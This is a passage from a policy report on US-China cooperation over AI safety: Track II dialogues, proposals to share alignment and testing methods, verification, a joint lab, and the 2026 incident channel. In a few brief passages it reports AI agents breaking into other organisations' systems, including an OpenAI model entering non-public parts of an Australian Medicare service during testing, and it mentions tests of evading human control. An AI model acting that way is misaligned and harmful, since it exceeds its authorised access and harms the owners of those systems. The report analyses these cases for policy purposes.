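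Tests of offensive abilities come last partly because a country may not want its rival to know how strong the rival's own weapons are. An army that can't measure what its AI can do will find it harder to plan an attack with it. Guest and Williams allow an exception if a rival is much more likely to cause an accident than to attack, because helping it test for dangerous abilities could then improve everyone's security. They don't estimate how likely that situation is.

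### What Chinese and American documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agenda topics in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers read the documents in their original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, using an adapted version of a Georgetown University classification. Two researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't measure how consistent the coding was, so the grades are informed judgements.

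The overlap was strong on reliability, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a range of groups. It was moderate on topics closer to alignment, including dangerous capabilities, interpretability, model evaluations and adversarial testing. It was weak on risk assessments, liability and what developers should disclose. Since sharing a method is a form of disclosure, an agreement to test models would probably be easier to reach than one to show each other how the models work.

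Two delegations could agree to test for chemical risks and then run quite different tests, a problem that a moderate grade can hide. CAICT tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but classed this as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused more on how much AI would add to an attacker's existing ability to make a weapon. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed the reference from a later draft.

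The findings are also becoming outdated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Chinese documents now include more about weapons and loss of control. The study is still a useful starting point for an agenda, but organisers would need to recheck each topic.

### Parallel safety work and open publication

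Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other did. The two would warn each other about new threats and share practices for detecting and limiting dangerous abilities. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and Track II groups would handle the rest. The exchange would run both ways, since China has more experience with legally required registration and testing of models.

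These talks don't require trust. If Chinese officials say they test for a risk, the Americans don't have to believe them, but a detailed conversation will often show whether the officials have thought seriously about that risk. Sheehan would walk away if Beijing only wanted to trade safety work for chips.

Sheehan's main examples of what to share are tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens and whether it can deliberately evade human control. Guest and Williams would put the evasion test in their lower-risk group and the pathogen test in their higher-risk group. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and would share only general approaches if the details were too risky. That could easily happen with the pathogen test, and a Chinese developer would then learn that it should test for this ability but not how to do so.

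*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, before the September talks between officials, goes further by proposing that the two governments jointly declare that the latest research on alignment and control should be public, and commit to publishing it. The paper argues that a better alignment technique gives no long-term competitive advantage, because keeping it secret makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. It might still help if only the American side published, especially if Chinese companies used the research in open-weight models.

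Publishing avoids the licensing and trust problems of a private briefing. But the claim about competitive advantage is too broad. InstructGPT showed that an alignment technique can make a product much better, and even a year's head start is valuable to a company. The proposal also has no test for separating alignment research from product research, so a lab could withhold its most valuable method by calling it product research.

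The think tank also suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, with time for questions from the Chinese side. This could be a good first exchange, though answering fully could reveal what the unreleased models can do.

### Verification and a joint laboratory

A group of Chinese and Western authors working with the Safe AI Forum focused on how each side could check the other's claims. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses how to turn a general goal into a checkable claim and three ways to check it: oversight, proof and infrastructure. For example, if a developer promised to run a set of safety tests on every model before release, an auditor could inspect its records, a cryptographic proof could show that the tests had run, or equipment in the data centre could record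 the computing. Shih, Song and colleagues say these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Some of this could work without much trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the Tsinghua centre's website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to develop such tools together.

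Verification could make sharing an alignment technique less risky, though it doesn't itself teach anyone a technique. If Anthropic gave DeepSeek a method for honest reporting on condition that DeepSeek used it, Anthropic would want to check. It could test any model DeepSeek released with open weights, but it would need verification for models DeepSeek kept on its own servers. Even then, proof that DeepSeek had used the method for safety wouldn't rule out other uses.

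*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the most radical proposal, which is that the two governments merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged lab the best in the world. They argue that a race for military supremacy is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because the side that is falling behind has a reason to attack first. Both countries would lose too much by giving up advanced AI, but software can be copied freely, so the leader could end the race by sharing its best model. A promise to share wouldn't be credible on its own, since either side could hide a better model. If the joint lab stayed ahead of every other lab, neither country would need to worry about that.

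Engineers from both countries would work together every day, so they would share alignment techniques and the tacit know-how behind them, along with everything else. Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the rivals as a benefit, and they want the two countries to have roughly equal shares of the computing power used to run the models. The United States has far more of this computing power, so it would be giving up its largest advantage.

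The proposal also doesn't fully solve the problem of secret models. Either government could send its second-best researchers to the joint lab and keep the best at home, and the other would find out only when the lab was no longer ahead. The lab would also make a separate version of its model for each country's political context and values, so American engineers might help align a model with the Chinese Communist Party's values.

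| Proposal | What the two sides would share | Recipients and channel | Objection it meets | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and Williams | Governance lessons and low-externality methods | Experts in Track II talks | Military use and lost lead | Some methods reveal details of the sender's systems |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Views on risks and policies both sides already discuss | Officials and experts in dialogues | Nearly all, because the starting material is public | It does little to improve a model |
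| Sheehan | Threats, tests and safeguards | Officials, with Track II for less sensitive subjects | Bargaining and bad faith | Tests can help build dangerous abilities |
| Center for American Progress | Alignment and control research | Everyone, through publication | Bad faith | Military use and lost lead |
| Shih and colleagues | Tools for checking claims | Authorities, researchers and companies in both countries | Bad faith | Inspectors may see too much |
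| Goldstein and Salib | Staff, methods, models and computing | Both governments, through one lab | Racing, by giving up the lead | Military use and obedience to the Party |

Guest and Williams offer the best rules for a Track II meeting. Open publication suits methods that add little to a model's capabilities. Verification would be most useful for an agreement that does not yet exist. The joint lab would need so much political agreement that most of the other proposals would be unnecessary.

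### How much influence the talks have

Edelman argues that Track II is useful because officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion on each subject, so they rely on outsiders to develop ideas. Some participants are well placed to pass those ideas on. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the leaders of China's AI safety association include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who have all signed IDAIS statements. The Tsinghua centre does research commissioned by several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry.

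It is much harder to show that the talks changed an official decision. CHAI announced the Ditchley statement on October 31, 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park and issued a declaration with similar concerns. The participants may have spoken to officials earlier that month, but the statement came too late to shape much of the declaration. At the London meeting, participants asked for cross-border sharing of threat information, and five months later the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as SCSP reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Many others had proposed such a channel, so the London meeting may have made no difference.

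The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are evidence against Track II dialogues having a strong influence on official diplomacy. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years, and a month earlier Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, had published advice on preparing for official talks. Yet Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Evidently, either the experts hadn't done the preparation the diplomats needed, or the diplomats hadn't used it.

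Hass has also heard much scepticism about Track II, both in government and since leaving it. For alignment techniques, the most serious doubt is whether participants have any authority over the labs. Only one of the 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement, Bowman, worked at a leading Western lab. Chinese companies have sent more senior people. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai.

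Z.ai's later conduct suggests that authority isn't enough either. Its chief executive had endorsed the Beijing statement's red lines against AI that carries out damaging cyberattacks by itself or makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to design. The company still released GLM-5.3 with weak refusals. Whether the model crosses the cyber line is debatable, but the company evidently didn't fix its refusals first, despite the endorsement. American labs can't claim to have respected the statement any better, since their own agents broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026.

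Official talks wouldn't necessarily include the labs. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" usually means companies aren't invited, although private companies built most of today's AI. The Center for American Progress wants a regular working group that includes companies as well as officials and scientists. An engineer who knows a method could then talk directly with an official who can say whether exporting it requires a licence.

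## Where company leaders and governments stand

Executives and officials who call for cooperation with China on AI safety usually mean that the two sides should talk. Some also want each country to warn the other about serious incidents. Fewer support sharing safety methods or jointly limiting how fast companies in both countries build more powerful models. Support for one of these proposals doesn't imply support for another. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed incident warnings in September 2026 and defended tighter chip controls two months later.

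### Anthropic

Dario Amodei first wanted democracies to build AI faster and now wants the whole industry to slow down, but he has consistently wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the advantage by scaling up quickly and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would later offer the benefits of AI to countries that gave up competing with it. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would prefer slower progress, but that an enforceable agreement with a geopolitical rival would be very hard to reach. He argued that if America stopped selling chips to China, the pace would depend on him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out.

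In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and thinks the prospects are best when the United States has a large lead. It expects such a lead to give the United States influence over AI safety in China. It also expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and to make governments afraid to regulate.

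The two governments agreed to hold AI talks in September, when the best Chinese models were only about four to nine months behind. Talks evidently don't require the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. Anthropic could reply that the agreement had little substance and that a bigger lead would win more. But if Beijing expects Washington to use a lead to set the terms, it has a reason to catch up before agreeing to anything important.

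The paper's passage on engagement is about identifying shared problems and developing ideas for dealing with them. In it, Anthropic neither offers Chinese developers any of its methods nor rules out doing so.

Amodei's essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further on joint limits. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Amodei divides the plan into three steps:

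1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

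The third step is a task for governments, and Amodei's outline of it doesn't mention sharing alignment techniques. The first step could still raise the question, because embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. If China and the United States used such evaluators to check each other's compliance, each would learn a great deal about the other's methods. Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit, and he doesn't suggest letting Chinese evaluators into Anthropic.

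He also thinks coordinated pacing could allow more time for alignment research while the United States keeps its lead. Keeping that lead makes the plan more acceptable to Washington but less so to Beijing, since China would be agreeing to stay behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, which hold back Chinese companies that compete with it on price. Slower development across the industry would hurt Anthropic's business too, though less than slowing down alone, which may be why only the first step is unilateral.

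### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closer to endorsing shared safety methods than most later company statements do. OpenAI expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, but thought sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The charter doesn't mention China or any other country.

In May 2023, more than three years before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues published *Governance of Superintelligence*. They suggested an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They also raised the option of a collective agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

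The following month, Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He said that China had some of the world's best AI talent, that aligning advanced systems would need the best minds from everywhere, and that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute. He went beyond calling for talks by inviting them to work on the same problem, but he did not promise to show Chinese developers how OpenAI trains its own models.

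The tone changed in 2024, when OpenAI blocked API access from China in July and Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world had to choose between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one. In February 2025, Altman reportedly said in Paris that OpenAI should try as hard as it could to work with China. But in March, two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled. In September 2026, OpenAI was still calling for cooperation on safety while defending the American lead.

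OpenAI had little Chinese competition when Altman spoke to the Beijing conference, but a great deal by 2025. That probably explains part of the change, but the US government was also taking a harder line on China, and OpenAI needs the government's goodwill for its data centres.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Hassabis has favoured international research for years. In February 2025, he called for a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to work on making very capable AI as safe as possible, alongside an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scientists at such a laboratory would have to share methods with each other, so whether this means sharing with China depends on who could join. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause in development if every other company and country agreed to one. That condition is demanding,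 and his support would not commit Google DeepMind to a pause until it was met.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has focused on competition, telling a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race between the United States and China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Microsoft's position on sharing safety methods is unclear from this testimony, and the company has long run a research laboratory in China.

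Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 for giving away whole models. He said that closing American models would do little to stop China, because its spies are good at stealing and a model fits on a thumb drive. On that view, withholding a safety method would be largely pointless. But Zuckerberg was defending Meta's business strategy, and stealing a model doesn't reveal everything about how its developer trained it.

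All four of the companies that build the best-known American models have also released safety tools that a Chinese developer can download:

- Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers, in December 2023.
- Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside its Gemma models, in July 2024.
- Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour, in October 2025.
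- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a safety policy that the user writes, in the same month.

These releases are better evidence than speeches of what the companies will share. All four tools filter, inspect or test a model, and none shows how to train a better one. The companies share methods that add little to a model's capabilities, and they publish them for everyone, so they never have to say whether they want China to have them.

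### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on chips, but there is no sign that they made safety talks conditional on lifting them.

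The two delegations also had different purposes. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, with specialists in AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, and the agencies that usually handle technical AI negotiations had supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the wider relationship. If so, its delegation was poorly suited to discussing an alignment technique, even if the Americans had wanted to explain one.

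In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This joint limit applied to the use of AI rather than its development, and neither country had to show the other how its systems worked.

Donald Trump's return to office then shifted the discussion towards chips. AI safety returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced it yet, although Trump and Bessent had both discussed it on television.

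Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose them to a country "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. That is hard to do when developers release open-weight models.

### The incident channel

Bessent made a more specific proposal on Sunday, September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent compared it to other cross-border activities and said the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other.

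China's commerce ministry counted that round of trade negotiations as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Geneva, security officials and diplomats discussed AI separately from trade. The officials who discuss it now also negotiate tariffs. The drawback is that either side can more easily offer progress on safety in exchange for something else.

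At the end of Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the US and China announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

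Neither government has explained publicly how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't identify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either country should do after a warning. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

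One of OpenAI's own incidents shows why the threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report. By reporting it, Washington would admit that an American model had broken into a Chinese government system, and might also reveal what an unreleased model could do. If Washington stayed silent and China discovered the intrusion, Beijing might assume it was deliberate.

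In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a list of what China and the United States still needed to settle. The first task it lists is a common scale of risk, because governments that define "major risk" differently can't coordinate their responses. The second is rules for reporting: which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that doesn't report. People involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September, so the two countries had left such details for November.

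The channel as announced would carry warnings but not alignment methods. If warned that a model had escaped its test environment, Chinese officials would know to look for intruders, but Chinese developers wouldn't learn how to train a model that doesn't escape. The reporting rules could narrow that difference if they required each side to explain what caused an incident.

### What happened in November

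Bessent came closest to supporting shared methods in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the United States expected the two sides to compare "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are alignment techniques in the broad sense, but "best practices" could mean anything from a list of risks to the actual tests. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither testing nor human control, as EconoTimes noted, so in early November the comparison was an American expectation rather than an agreed agenda.

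Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the account by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump called for stronger cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. At the summit, Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

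The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. However, Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's version. Official summaries leave things out, so Bessent may well be right, but until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is less certain than the one in Lima.

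In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The administration evidently considers incident warnings compatible with chip controls.

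It isn't clear whether the separate AI talks planned for November took place. As of November 17, the governments hadn't announced a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for November and didn't mention a session. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a result. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have treated the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. Either way, the public has seen no agreed incident threshold or exchange of testing practices. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

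Abiri wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's proposal to compare pre-release testing would be a start and would bring the official talks much closer to covering alignment techniques.

### Beijing's position

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and treats talks with Washington as a supplement. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the new dialogue would be a sufficient global framework, Guo repeated that position and said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

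On paper, the Chinese government is more open to sharing methods than the US government. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, calls for countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. That would cover alignment techniques, along with everything else American labs want to protect. A country that is behind has more to gain from such a rule. The initiative doesn't commit any Chinese company to explain its safety work, and most publish little of it.

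Beijing usually complains that American proposals come with restrictions attached. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a November 12 editorial, supported AI dialogue as a way to control risks. It also accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-tech exports to China.

China's commerce ministry responded similarly to Amodei's September essay, in which he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

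The state-run *Global Times* interviewed three Chinese researchers about the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics and AI research in Shenzhen, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security.

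Xiang's criticism is fair but incomplete. Amodei could answer that he wants a lead because he doubts anyone can verify a Chinese promise to slow down, but he would still be asking China to accept both the chip controls and the limits. The published reactions don't establish whether Beijing would agree to slow down if the chip controls were dropped. Despite the anger, the two governments announced their dialogue less than two weeks later.

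### Congress, Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Congress has no common position on AI talks with China, but its members have mostly proposed to restrict contact. Senator Hawley introduced a bill against joint research, and two House chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from sensitive work. Congress has restricted contact with China before. Since 2011, the Wolf amendment has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress approves it or the agency certifies that it poses no security risk. A similar rule for AI could stop federal bodies such as CAISI from exchanging tests with a Chinese partner, though it wouldn't stop a company from publishing a method.

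Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly but California could try cooperation with China first and build trust. The state could share its experience of regulating AI companies, but federal export law would still apply to any private method.

Britain brought China into the official discussion early. It invited Beijing to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, over the objections of some Conservative politicians, and China signed the resulting declaration with the United States and the European Union. Britain has also done more than most governments to share a tool, and Chinese researchers already use its Inspect software. However, Britain refused to sign the broader AI declaration that China signed at the Paris summit in February 2025, because it wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The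 United States didn't sign either.

The European Union signed in both places. Its main influence on Chinese developers comes from its market, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe.

Singapore has tried to work with everyone. It hosts the Singapore Consensus and has open-sourced its testing toolkit, AI Verify. It also belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members, which did not initially include China, have run joint tests and compared methods, the sort of exchange Bessent described in November.

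### Who supports what

"Not addressed" in this table means that the statements and actions described above leave the question open. It doesn't mean opposition.

| Company or government | Talking | Incident warnings | Sharing safety methods | Joint limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, preferably with a large US lead | Not addressed | Publishes some tools; no offer to Chinese developers | Yes, if governments can verify them |
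| OpenAI | Yes | Not addressed | Publishes some tools; invited Chinese alignment research in 2023 | Suggested a yearly limit in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through international research | Not addressed | Publishes some tools; wants a joint laboratory | Yes, if everyone agrees |
| Microsoft | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Meta | Not addressed | Not addressed | Publishes some tools | Not addressed |
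| US administration | Yes | Yes | Expects to exchange testing practices | Opposes global regulation; reports an agreement on human involvement in military decisions |
| Congress | No common position | No common position | Some members want to restrict it | No common position |
| China | Yes, with the UN as the main channel | Yes | Yes in general terms, with no specific method | Wants shared rules and human control; no stated limit on pace |
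| Britain | Yes | Not addressed | Publishes testing software | Not addressed |
| European Union | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Has its own rules for models sold in Europe |
| Singapore | Yes, as a host | Not addressed | Publishes testing software | Not addressed |
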